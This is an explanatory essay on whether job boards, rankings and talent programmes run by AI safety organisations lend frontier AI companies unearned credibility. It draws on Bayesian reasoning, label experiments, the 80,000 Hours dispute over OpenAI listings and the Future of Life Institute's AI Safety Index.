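# Do Endorsements from AI Safety Organisations Give AI Companies Unearned Credibility?

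## What safety-washing is and how an endorsement can produce it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their makers never wanted. This work takes place both in non-profit organisations and inside frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these non-profits also advertise jobs, grade firms on their conduct, or train researchers who later join those firms, all of which involve choosing among companies.

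Some people in the field worry that a reader who sees a respected safety organisation advertise jobs at a company may conclude that the company handles dangerous technology carefully, even if the organisation does not think so. Others reply that job listings put conscientious people where the risks are, and that public grades push companies to behave better. Judging between these views requires knowing how much an endorsement changes people's opinion of a company and how much it should.

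That opinion has commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits the company's safety-first position with reassuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors' models. The wider public is harder to reassure. The same article cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought that AI does more harm than good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI systems to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct testing by government. An independent safety organisation can therefore give a company credibility that the company cannot easily create for itself.

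### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Safety-washing means leading people to think that a company or product is safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Writers on AI safety forums took up the word in 2022, modelling it on greenwashing, which means misleading people about a company's environmental conduct. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet while saving money on laundry. *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, applies a related term, also based on greenwashing, to technology companies that published lists of AI principles and appointed ethics panels. It argues that these companies' publicity sometimes gave an impression of change that nobody could verify.

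*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) described how an AI company might safety-wash. The company can choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It can use the word "safety" for other qualities the public wants, such as a chatbot that avoids hateful remarks. It can also set up a safety team to show journalists, but give the team little power. Vaintrob feared that people would then lose track of what matters, feel safer than they should, and take jobs at harmful companies or give them money without knowing about the harm. The company would also lose a reason to improve, because it would already have the approval that improvement might have won.

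The safety team is the item on that list most relevant to endorsements. An outside organisation that advertises the team's vacancies lends its name to the display, and it may have no way of knowing how much power the team has.

A commenter on Vaintrob's post raised a problem that is less serious for greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about which approach to AI safety is right. The commenter argued from the view that present-day harms deserve attention and extinction risk does not, and feared that people would use the term "safety-washing" to attack those with a different research agenda. Vaintrob at least partly conceded the point. The warning is fair, because nobody can check an accusation of safety-washing, or an endorsement, without some statement of what "careful" means.

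Machine-learning researchers also use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting a general gain in a model's capabilities as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They took the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

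Scores on some safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training compute. For comparison, ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model and announce the result as an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues added that a low correlation removes only one way a benchmark can be misleading and does not by itself make the benchmark good.

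The narrower sense of safety-washing is about what a benchmark measures, and the broader sense is about what people believe about a company. Both apply when an outside organisation uses benchmark results to grade companies. If the benchmarks mostly track capability, the company with the biggest model gets a better safety grade because of its model's size.

### Three kinds of curated endorsement

A curated endorsement is a listing, ranking or programme whose selections people can read as approval, whether or not approval is intended. The endorser is the organisation that makes the selections. A website that listed every vacancy in the industry would not be endorsing any company, because it would not be selecting among them.

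Job listings are the most familiar kind of endorsement. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs a job board that has included hand-picked posts at frontier AI companies, despite objections from some of its readers. Company rankings are another kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on their safety practices, and Anthropic came first in the summer edition with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Talent programmes are the third and last kind. MATS, a fellowship that trains newcomers in AI safety research, pairs them with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier companies, and some of its alumni later take jobs there.

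The object of an endorsement is what the endorser approves of, which may be a role, a team, a practice or the whole company. Suppose the editor of a safety organisation's job board lists a job on a company's security team. The editor believes that the job is real, that it has some influence, and that a good person in it would reduce the chance of someone stealing a dangerous model. The editor can believe all this without thinking well of the company, and may want a competent person guarding its models because the company seems reckless. But readers see the company's name on a safety organisation's website, and may take the listing as approval of the company itself.

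Unearned credit is the gap between what an audience concludes from an endorsement and what the endorser's evidence supports. "Unearned" here refers to the evidence, so even a careful company can receive unearned credit. If careless companies could have obtained the same listing just as easily, readers who trust the careful company because of its listing are right by luck.

Safety-washing does not require anyone to lie. Vaintrob cites a Forbes classification of "AI ethics washing" that ranges from acting in ignorance, through stretching good intentions too far and putting a spin on the facts, to telling outright lies. Curated endorsement adds a case at the innocent end. The company fills a vacancy, the endorser describes the vacancy accurately, and the reader draws a natural inference but still ends up with a false picture. This needs a different remedy from fraud, since exposing lies would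 not prevent it.

### How far a selection should move a reader

A selection carries information when it favours some companies over others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio here is the rate at which careful companies receive the endorsement divided by the rate at which careless ones do. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of company receive the endorsement equally often, and a reader should ignore it.

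Suppose a reader thinks a company has a 30% chance of being careful, then finds it on a safety organisation's job board. The reader assumes that the board lists 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, so a careful company is four times as likely to be listed. On that assumption, the listing raises the odds that the company is careful from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of about 63%. But the board actually lists 90% of careful companies and 75% of careless ones, so the odds should rise only by a factor of 1.2, to 0.51, a probability of about 34%. The difference of 29 percentage points is unearned credit.

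| | Careful companies listed | Careless companies listed | Likelihood ratio | Belief if listed | Belief if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader assumes | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| What the board does | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% | 15% |

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, of which 300 are careful. The board lists 270 careful companies and 525 careless ones, so about a third of the listed companies are careful. The reader thinks the board is much stricter than it is, and so gives each of the 795 listed companies a 63% chance of being careful and each of the 205 others a 10% chance. The reader therefore expects about 520 careful companies, when there are only 300. The reader slightly underrates the unlisted companies, but there are few of them, so the industry as a whole looks better than it is.

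In the example, the safety organisation lists three-quarters of careless companies because it screens jobs, and a careless company can have a useful job to fill. The ratio could even drop below 1 if the editors believed that good people do most good at the worst companies, since they would then have reason to list careless companies more often than careful ones. A well-informed reader would then take a listing as a mildly bad sign about the company, even though the board might be doing its job very well.

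The size of the error also depends on the reader's starting point. With the same two ratios, someone who begins at 10% moves to 31% when the evidence supports only 12%, a gap of 19 points, and someone who begins at 70% moves to 90% when it supports 74%, a gap of 16 or 17. The gap is widest for a prior of about 31%, so the example is close to the worst case. A misleading list distorts the views of people in doubt more than those of people who have already made up their minds, and people in doubt are presumably the ones who consult it.

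Further endorsements can increase the error. If the reader finds the company on a second list and again assumes a ratio of 4, their belief rises to 87%. If the true ratio for each list is 1.2, the two lists together justify a belief of 38% at most. They justify less if both organisations relied on the same published policy from the company, because the second list would then repeat evidence the first had already used.

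The same rule works downwards. If a rater gives a failing grade to 10% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones, the ratio for a failing grade is 0.2, and the reader who started at 30% should drop to about 8%. This is the main reason to treat rankings separately from job boards. Readers are more likely to notice a published F than a company's absence from a job board, which shows only the companies that got through. Axios reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades in the summer 2026 index, and those grades are unlikely to have helped them. A middling grade is harder to interpret, because it can lower a reader's opinion of a company while still placing it above its rivals.

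### Halo effects and costly signals

Besides misjudging the board's standards, readers can mistake what those standards apply to. This can happen through the halo effect, in which people let a good impression of one trait, or of one part of a company, influence their judgement of the rest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who thought well of a soldier's physique also tended to rate his intelligence and character highly, more so than the true connection between these traits could explain. An AI company might make a good impression through an excellent interpretability team, whose researchers study what goes on inside a model. The team's public papers are impressive but are poor evidence about whether the company would delay a profitable release. A reader who thinks well of the company because of them may still treat them as good evidence.

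An endorsement could have a high likelihood ratio for the claim "this team does good work" and a ratio near 1 for the claim "this company is careful". Because of the halo effect, people apply the high ratio to the second claim as well. An endorser can therefore be scrupulous in assessing the team and still create a lot of unearned credit for the company.

The economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 model of the job market shows what would make an endorsement informative about the company itself. Some applicants are worth a wage of 1 and others a wage of 2. Employers can't tell which are which, so they decide to pay 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to everyone else. Studying is harder for less productive applicants, so suppose the diploma costs them 1.5 and costs the more productive 0.75. Since the diploma raises the wage by 1, only the more productive applicants enrol. The diploma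 then sorts applicants perfectly, even if the course taught them nothing. If the course were so easy that these costs fell to 0.5 and 0.25, everybody would enrol and the diploma would tell employers nothing about who was more productive.

To be credible, a signal must be harder on companies that lack the quality than on those that have it. A large donation to a safety charity is expensive, but it fails this test because it is equally expensive for a careful and a careless company of the same wealth. Letting outside auditors read internal documents and publish what they find passes, because the careless company has more to fear from the findings. A binding promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test also passes, because the company whose models fail loses the most.

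By this standard, a company's statements about safety are weak evidence, because a careless company can make them as easily as a careful one. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. A place on a job board is also weak evidence, because it requires a suitable vacancy, which either kind of company can create and has reason to advertise. An endorser can make its listings better evidence by requiring something that careless companies would refuse to give, though it will then list fewer posts.

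### Experiments with labels on AI products

The closest tests of whether people respond to endorsements as the example supposes are experiments on certification labels and trust seals for AI products. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 residents of Switzerland, a sample representative of the population by age and gender. Each respondent chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendation, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated the same systems again, this time assuming the systems had earned the label.

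Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes systems. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. These are small to medium effects by the usual conventions. The design probably overstates the label's effect somewhat, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, and respondents who have just read about a certificate can guess which way the researchers expect their ratings to go.

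The interviews also show people misunderstanding what the label endorses. The label rests on 35 criteria under four headings. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" roughly as the certifiers did, but only two had the right idea of "fair user interaction". None of the headings covers accuracy, and some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI.

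de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, supplied the missing comparison group. They ran three experiments that assigned people at random to see a system with or without a label for trustworthy AI. The first two used convenience samples of 128 and 232 people, mostly living in Germany, who imagined applying for a job through an AI that screens candidates. The label raised trust in both. In the second experiment a version that spelled out seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust further than a plain one. Participants who saw the longer version learned what the certifiers looked at, but learned nothing about how strictly they looked.

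The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a labelled system rated its competence and reliability at 5.06, while those who saw the same system without a label rated it at 4.27. All participants then rated another system that had no label. Those who had seen a label earlier gave it 3.92, and the others gave it 4.21. The label thus raised ratings of the system that carried it but lowered ratings of the next one, as one would expect if people believe that certifiers reject bad systems. The stakes made no difference this time, which fits poorly with the Swiss result.

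Labels with several levels come closer to a ranking. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust and intention to use rose with each level, and both were lower for products with a red light than for products with no label. Participants knew which criteria the label covered, but Pfeuffer deliberately gave no thresholds for the three levels, so they did not know what a product needed to get a green light. They still adjusted their trust to the label, so each of them must have imagined figures something like the 80% and 20% in the example.

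Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a yellow one. This differs from the spillover that de Almeida and colleagues found, perhaps because their participants read that the system had not received a certificate, whereas Pfeuffer's saw no label. Most readers of a job board are like Pfeuffer's participants, since nobody publishes a list of the companies missing from it.

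Pfeuffer also looked for something like a halo effect by asking participants at the end what they thought of each product's brand. The label made no difference, and the data were about 25 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This is evidence against the label's effect spreading automatically from product to maker, but participants had seen each made-up brand only once, next to a single product. Pfeuffer suggests that repeated pairing might give a different result, and a frontier AI company whose name appears on a safety organisation's website every week is repeatedly paired with that organisation.

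Bad marks may have less effect than Pfeuffer's red light suggests. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot prone to flattery. Participants saw no label, a plain notice that they were dealing with an AI, or a warning about either the flattery or its effects on users. The plain notice had no measurable effect. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had only a limited effect on whether people followed its advice. If this carries over to failing grades for companies, the grades may shift opinion a little but hardly change behaviour.

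Other studies have found no effect of labels. The preregistered online study *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals in general did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work on labels and lists further null results alongside positive ones from online shopping. It also describes a possible tipping point beyond which people already trust a system so much that a label adds nothing. The audience of safety organisations consists largely of people who trust them, like the participants whose trust rose in *In seal we trust?*, so the effect of their endorsements may be closer to the strong results than to the null ones.

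The effect seems to weaken with experience. *Certified But Imperfect*, a digest of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises an experiment in which 644 people identified bacterial infestations with the help of an AI. Before using it, those with a certified system trusted it about 11% more and were somewhat less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mostly on how reliable the system was, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one. Users of a diagnostic tool can find out within an hour whether it works, but people judging whether a company would handle a dangerous model responsibly get no such feedback until it has to handle one, so they have less to correct a first impression.

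Nobody appears to have measured what readers infer about a company from a safety organisation's job board, ranking or fellowship. The label experiments make it plausible that readers do draw such inferences, particularly if they trust the endorser, and suggest that the average effect is modest. They provide little evidence of the effect's size for well-known companies, and points on a trust scale can't be converted into probabilities. The 29 points in the example were calculated from invented numbers.

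This would not be hard to measure. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which people chose whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. They varied how many of the systems were bad and how much participants learned about them, then compared the choices with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A similar study could show readers a company with or without its place on a real list, ask how likely it is that the company is careful, and compare the answers with the rates at which the endorser accepts careful and careless companies. Those rates would be harder to estimate, because the endorser would need a record of the companies it turned down as well as those it accepted, and some independent way of telling which were careful.

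## Job boards that list roles at AI companies

Staff at 80,000 Hours fill its job board by regularly checking the vacancy pages of a list of employers and taking suggestions from experts and the public. They choose roles that could help someone tackle one of the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or that build "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would make a person more useful later. According to the board's FAQ, staff normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they already know the employer and the type of role. They look longer at unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult outsiders.

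According to the same FAQ, a listing means that 80,000 Hours endorses the role, not the organisation. Staff may dislike the employer's mission and think little of its other vacancies. 80,000 Hours advises readers to treat a listing as a "positive signal" about the vacancy and the absence of one as neutral. But by Bayes' rule, if a listing counts in a role's favour, its absence must count at least slightly against it. This effect is negligible for a small charity that staff may never have come across. It is larger for a company such as OpenAI, where staff list only a small fraction of the vacancies and sometimes omit others because they judge them unfavourably.

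In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and marked all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". FAR AI, a research organisation, had the next most roles, with 17. The board used the same one-line description for all three companies, calling them frontier AI research and product companies with teams working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), policy and security. 80,000 Hours used to list a broader range of roles at these companies, but narrowed it during a dispute that lasted more than a year.

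### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Remmelt, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, wrote to 80,000 Hours about its listings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the jobs, such as IT support and product management, had no obvious link with safety. The staff removed one listing and replied that articles on their website justified the rest. Remmelt explained what those articles left out, and the conversation petered out. Remmelt later described the exchange in a comment on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024).

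80,000 Hours defended such jobs as good for people's careers. Its June 2023 advice described the top AI companies as high-performing, fast-growing organisations with excellent reputations, where a newcomer could learn a lot and gain a credential. In February 2024, after Remmelt had made the complaint public, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at one could be "the best career step for some of our readers", even outside safety, and called this the core reason for listing the jobs. That defence is hard to distinguish from an endorsement of the companies, since a credential is valuable only if other people respect whoever issued it. Listing jobs outside safety also meant that a safety organisation was helping to staff the companies' ordinary business.

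Conor Barnes, who manages the board, followed up with Remmelt to say that staff had removed a listing for a prompt engineer, someone who works out how best to word instructions to a model, because it fell below their bar for inclusion. Barnes also said that the descriptions of leading AI companies were supposed to link to 80,000 Hours' article on working at one, but an edit a few weeks earlier had accidentally removed the links and staff hadn't noticed.

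That spring several senior researchers left OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team. On 3 July Raemon called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power and, Raemon wrote, had provided nothing close to that. OpenAI had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board of directors, had accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of giving the directors false information about the company's safety processes. Several former employees doubted that OpenAI's safety culture was adequate for the technology it was trying to build. Raemon concluded that safety organisations shouldn't give such a company free marketing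 or treat it as in good standing.

Barnes answered the same day and conceded much of this. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But he saw the board as a way for job-seekers to find useful work, not as an endorsement of organisations. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work. Over the next five weeks, Barnes twice rewrote the note about OpenAI that accompanied its vacancies.

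| | OpenAI is a ... company | On the jobs listed | On its other jobs | The linked article covers | Further warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | "leading" | nothing | nothing | "considerations" | "news stories relating to their safety work" |
| 5 July 2024 | "leading" | "We recommend specific positions" | "do not necessarily recommend" | "considerations" | none |
| 8 August 2024 | "frontier" | "We post specific opportunities" | "do not necessarily recommend" | "concerns about doing harm" | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

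The August note is more cautious than the first. Barnes kept it short, hoping people would notice it and follow the links. But he had told the forum that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities, and people considering jobs there could not learn this from any version of the note.

### Endorsing a role but not the company

Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board in the thread under Raemon's post, argued that a company can do great harm while the right person in the right job there does great good. Information security is the clearest example. Barnes pointed out that even a thoroughly reckless company wants to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and the world also benefits when they don't leak, so the employee's work is useful even if the company's intentions aren't good. Raemon still favoured removing these jobs, but admitted having no decisive argument for doing so.

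Alignment research depends on the company far more, because a researcher needs computing power, access to models and managers who will act on the results. Another commenter, Rebecca, argued that anyone who recommends such a job is vouching that the company functions well enough for a newcomer to do it. The superalignment team's experience had just shown that such an assurance could be wrong. Anyone who endorses a research role therefore also endorses the employer to some extent, even if they don't intend to.

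The board's staff also have to tell a real safety job from a nominal one. Raemon reviewed OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher, whose duties were largely writing code and running machine-learning experiments, and estimated a 60% chance that it was a capabilities job that paid lip service to alignment. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie, though he would reconsider if, for instance, the team published no relevant research for about a year. Raemon replied that a company can describe its work ambiguously, or be wrong about its value, without lying. Raemon's argument is stronger, because even a careless company can easily write such a description. Published research is better evidence, but a new team won't have any yet.

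80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles instead. Someone who applies because of a well-chosen listing could therefore end up in a job that 80,000 Hours would not have listed.

Barnes has since set out firmer limits in forum comments (*All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*). The board doesn't post capabilities roles at frontier companies, roles that staff consider harmful on balance, or roles that a person would have to do badly to do good. Staff might post a role in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a reader of the board would make it better, though Barnes couldn't immediately think of an example. Geoffrey Miller objected that nobody has made a serious argument that humans can keep a superintelligent AI aligned. If humans can't,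 he argued, all safety research at companies trying to build one is safety-washing. On that view, no screening could make a listing good, so Miller is objecting more to the research itself than to how the board chooses jobs.

The exception for unusually good recruits assumes that the board's readers can resist a company's influence better than other applicants can. Raemon doubted this. Raemon thought that a job at OpenAI was worth even discussing only with about the top 0.5% of effective altruists, who could keep their own judgement under social pressure, and that such people rarely find jobs through a job board.

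### What a listing adds when the company is famous

Elizabeth, another commenter on Raemon's post, asked who would do good work at OpenAI only because of the listing. Suppose Alice first learns from 80,000 Hours that OpenAI has safety jobs. OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so not having heard of them is a sign that she wouldn't contribute much. Bob already knows about the jobs but can't decide whether to apply, and the listing may sway him, mainly through the halo effect of 80,000 Hours' reputation. Elizabeth made an exception for information security, since specialists might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. Kaufman granted that the listings for safety researchers might not improve anyone's plans, but thought that in that case they also did little harm.

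The argument leaves out a third kind of reader. Carol knows OpenAI well and wants to work on safety, but she doesn't check its vacancies every week. The board offers daily alerts, and its staff have narrowed OpenAI's vacancies to 28 they consider relevant. This saves her time and may alert her to an opening she would have missed, even if her opinion of OpenAI doesn't improve. But it helps her only if she trusts 80,000 Hours to recognise a real safety job, so the benefit depends on the same reputation that sways Bob. Nobody in the dispute gave figures on how many readers resemble Bob or Carol.

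The commenter JackM argued that OpenAI will fill its vacancies anyway, so it is better that they go to people who worry about safety. Raemon replied that whoever gets the offer is probably slightly better at the work than the runner-up, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. In its own advice, 80,000 Hours rejects the argument that someone else would take the job anyway, for much the same reason. By the same reasoning, a slightly better recruit is an advantage in a useful job such as security. Both arguments concern only the person who takes the job. Many more people see a listing than apply, and its main effect on them may be on what they think of the company.

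### Disclaimers on a handpicked list

Casual visitors are also unlikely to read the FAQ. They first see the line at the top of 80,000 Hours' *Jobs* page, which in August 2026 read "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career".

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on Raemon's post, thought many readers would inevitably take a listing as approval of the employer, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good through their work. He argued that disclaimers help only a little, since 80,000 Hours really does approve of many of the organisations it lists. Readers who notice this learn that a listing usually means approval, and will assume the same of OpenAI. Elizabeth suspected that warnings could backfire, since people may suppose that only an exceptional opportunity would justify advertising such a dangerous job. If so, the warning would raise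 their opinion of the role but not of the company, which is close to what Barnes wants them to conclude.

A warning can't help readers who don't see it. Linda Linsefors looked for the OpenAI disclaimer in late July 2024, almost three weeks after Barnes first rewrote it, and couldn't find it. This and the links that disappeared unnoticed earlier that year are only two incidents, but both suggest that the caveats were easy to miss.

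Cotton-Barratt said he would move towards thinking the current approach was good if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of the people browsing the board thought 80,000 Hours was "kind of endorsing" the organisations, though that result would surprise him. Kaufman, who took the other side, would change his view if many readers turned out to be newcomers who paid little attention to disclaimers and took a listing to mean that anyone in the job would do a lot of good. Much the same survey could test both views, but nobody appears to have carried it out.

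The closest evidence is an informal Twitter poll from 2023 or earlier, about a different misunderstanding. Of 140 respondents, 55% hadn't known that the 80,000 Hours job board included jobs meant to build career capital as well as jobs with a direct impact, and thought that this mattered. The respondents were self-selected, and the question was about why roles are listed, not what a listing implies about the employer. Still, most of them had missed the explanation 80,000 Hours had published. The board now has a filter that excludes career-development roles, so visitors can see the distinction without opening the FAQ.

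### The board as a rating agency

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in the thread under Raemon's post that 80,000 Hours needed to be willing to criticise companies harshly. He said that the effective altruism community, and 80,000 Hours in particular, in many ways act as a rating agency, and that a rating agency unable to give bad ratings fails at its main task. He cited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, as a precedent. Effective altruists had held up its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka wrote that many people had taken the community's good opinion of Bankman-Fried and FTX seriously, and that this had caused enormous harm.

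The Bankman-Fried case shows that misplaced praise can do harm, but Habryka's demand for negative ratings, which he drew from that case, fits OpenAI better. Most of those who praised Bankman-Fried presumably knew nothing of the fraud, so they lacked the evidence for a bad rating as well as the habit of giving one. The evidence about OpenAI was public and the job board's manager accepted much of it, yet job-seekers got only a mild note.

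Habryka drafted a franker description, which likened working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company hoping to reduce the harm it does, and recommended against every job there outside security and safety. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed that 80,000 Hours was acting as a rating agency, but he disliked the draft's bluntness. He argued that if an adviser publicly describes a company as a hostile place to work, the company may treat the adviser as hostile too, and applicants will then have to hide where they heard of the job. Habryka would rather put up with retaliation than protect OpenAI's reputation by withholding what applicants needed to know.

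In his rewrite, Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison but introduced it more gently, after the remark that it was "not obviously good" to help OpenAI with its mission. Rohin Shah pointed out that the new paragraph would describe Anthropic just as well, and Cotton-Barratt replied that he would keep a separate passage on OpenAI's conduct. Shah's objection applies more strongly to the board's list of organisations in 2026, where the three companies share one description. A visitor who reads only that list can't tell that 80,000 Hours ever had particular doubts about OpenAI.

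The two also differed over how much to expect of readers. Habryka was wary of treating them as unsophisticated, and wanted the board to recommend the jobs it judged best after weighing everything, including those that were awkward to explain. Cotton-Barratt answered that any audience includes people who form an impression from a quick look, and that the board should try not to mislead them. Habryka accepted this, and wanted a listing to be true at a glance as well as on closer reading. By that standard, a listing is flawed if most visitors miss its caveat, even if they are clever, because clever people also skim.

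### The narrower board of 2026

In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), 80,000 Hours' job board manager announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. AI had advanced faster than the manager expected, and 80,000 Hours thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. The board would keep posting junior roles in those fields, largely because they teach skills that people could later use in work on AI.

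The announcement also says that the board has always had an impact "bar", which excludes some people's best personal options but gives "clarity for our audience about what we think the best options are". This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a listing only gives access to an opportunity. If the bar exists to show readers the best options, they are right to treat each listing as an endorsement of the role. The endorsement is also stronger than it was in 2024, because the board can now list a safety job at OpenAI but not a senior job at a global health charity.

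Since an earlier shift towards AI in 2025, roughly 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant roles, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. 80,000 Hours cited these figures to show that its audience already cared mostly about AI. Such an audience may know the companies better than the casual visitors Cotton-Barratt had in mind. But clicks don't show whether anyone read a caveat. They also partly reflect which jobs were listed, since according to Barnes the 2025 shift had already raised the bar for jobs unrelated to AI safety.

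80,000 Hours' choices also reach people who never visit its board. The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, which 80,000 Hours recommends to people looking for other kinds of work, takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another career-advice organisation. In November 2026 it listed an OpenAI job on the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The entry promised "Direct high impact on an important cause". Its description, written by an AI, contained no caution about OpenAI and was followed by links to two more OpenAI jobs. A June entry for an OpenAI job forecasting catastrophic risks, at $325,000 a year, made the same promise.

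The banner above the November entry invites visitors to browse openings "at high-impact organisations". This wording praises the employer as well as the role, whereas 80,000 Hours takes care to endorse only the role. Someone who finds the same job on both boards may also treat a single judgement as two separate endorsements.

The FAQ refers readers to the article on working at a frontier company, which contains the fullest caveats. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks that some jobs in safety research, governance and security at these companies are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk of catastrophe, but that the overwhelming majority of jobs there, including marketing, fundraising and HR, probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. It advises against taking those jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome"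 about it. It also advises people who join to keep friends outside the company, watch for changes in their duties and stay financially able to quit.

The article is also much franker about OpenAI than the note on the board was. It describes the directors' attempt to dismiss Altman, the missing computing power and the company's efforts to end direct control by its non-profit parent, and it expresses doubt that OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. An applicant who follows the links and reads it in late 2026 will have a fair idea of 80,000 Hours' reservations, though perhaps not an up-to-date one. 80,000 Hours last revised the article substantially in August 2024. The list of leading companies dates from that summer, and the account of OpenAI's conduct stops in 2025.

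## Rankings that grade AI companies on safety

Habryka complained that 80,000 Hours acted as a rating agency but would not give bad ratings. The AI Safety Index does give bad ratings, and many of them. It is published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies. The summer 2026 edition, published on 7 July, covered nine companies.

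### How the index reaches a grade

Companies are included in the index because they build powerful models, so inclusion doesn't imply approval. The institute's staff started with a public leaderboard of model capabilities from 11 April 2026, considered how much each company was still investing, and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten but kept its place for one more edition.

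Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, which they grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release |
| Current harms | 9 | safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | published rules for identifying, measuring and reducing risks |
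| Existential safety | 4 | plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | published instructions to models, incident reports, stance on legislation |

Most of the evidence came from documents that companies had published by 3 June 2026, along with news reports and outside research. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can earn a little credit by cooperating with the institute.

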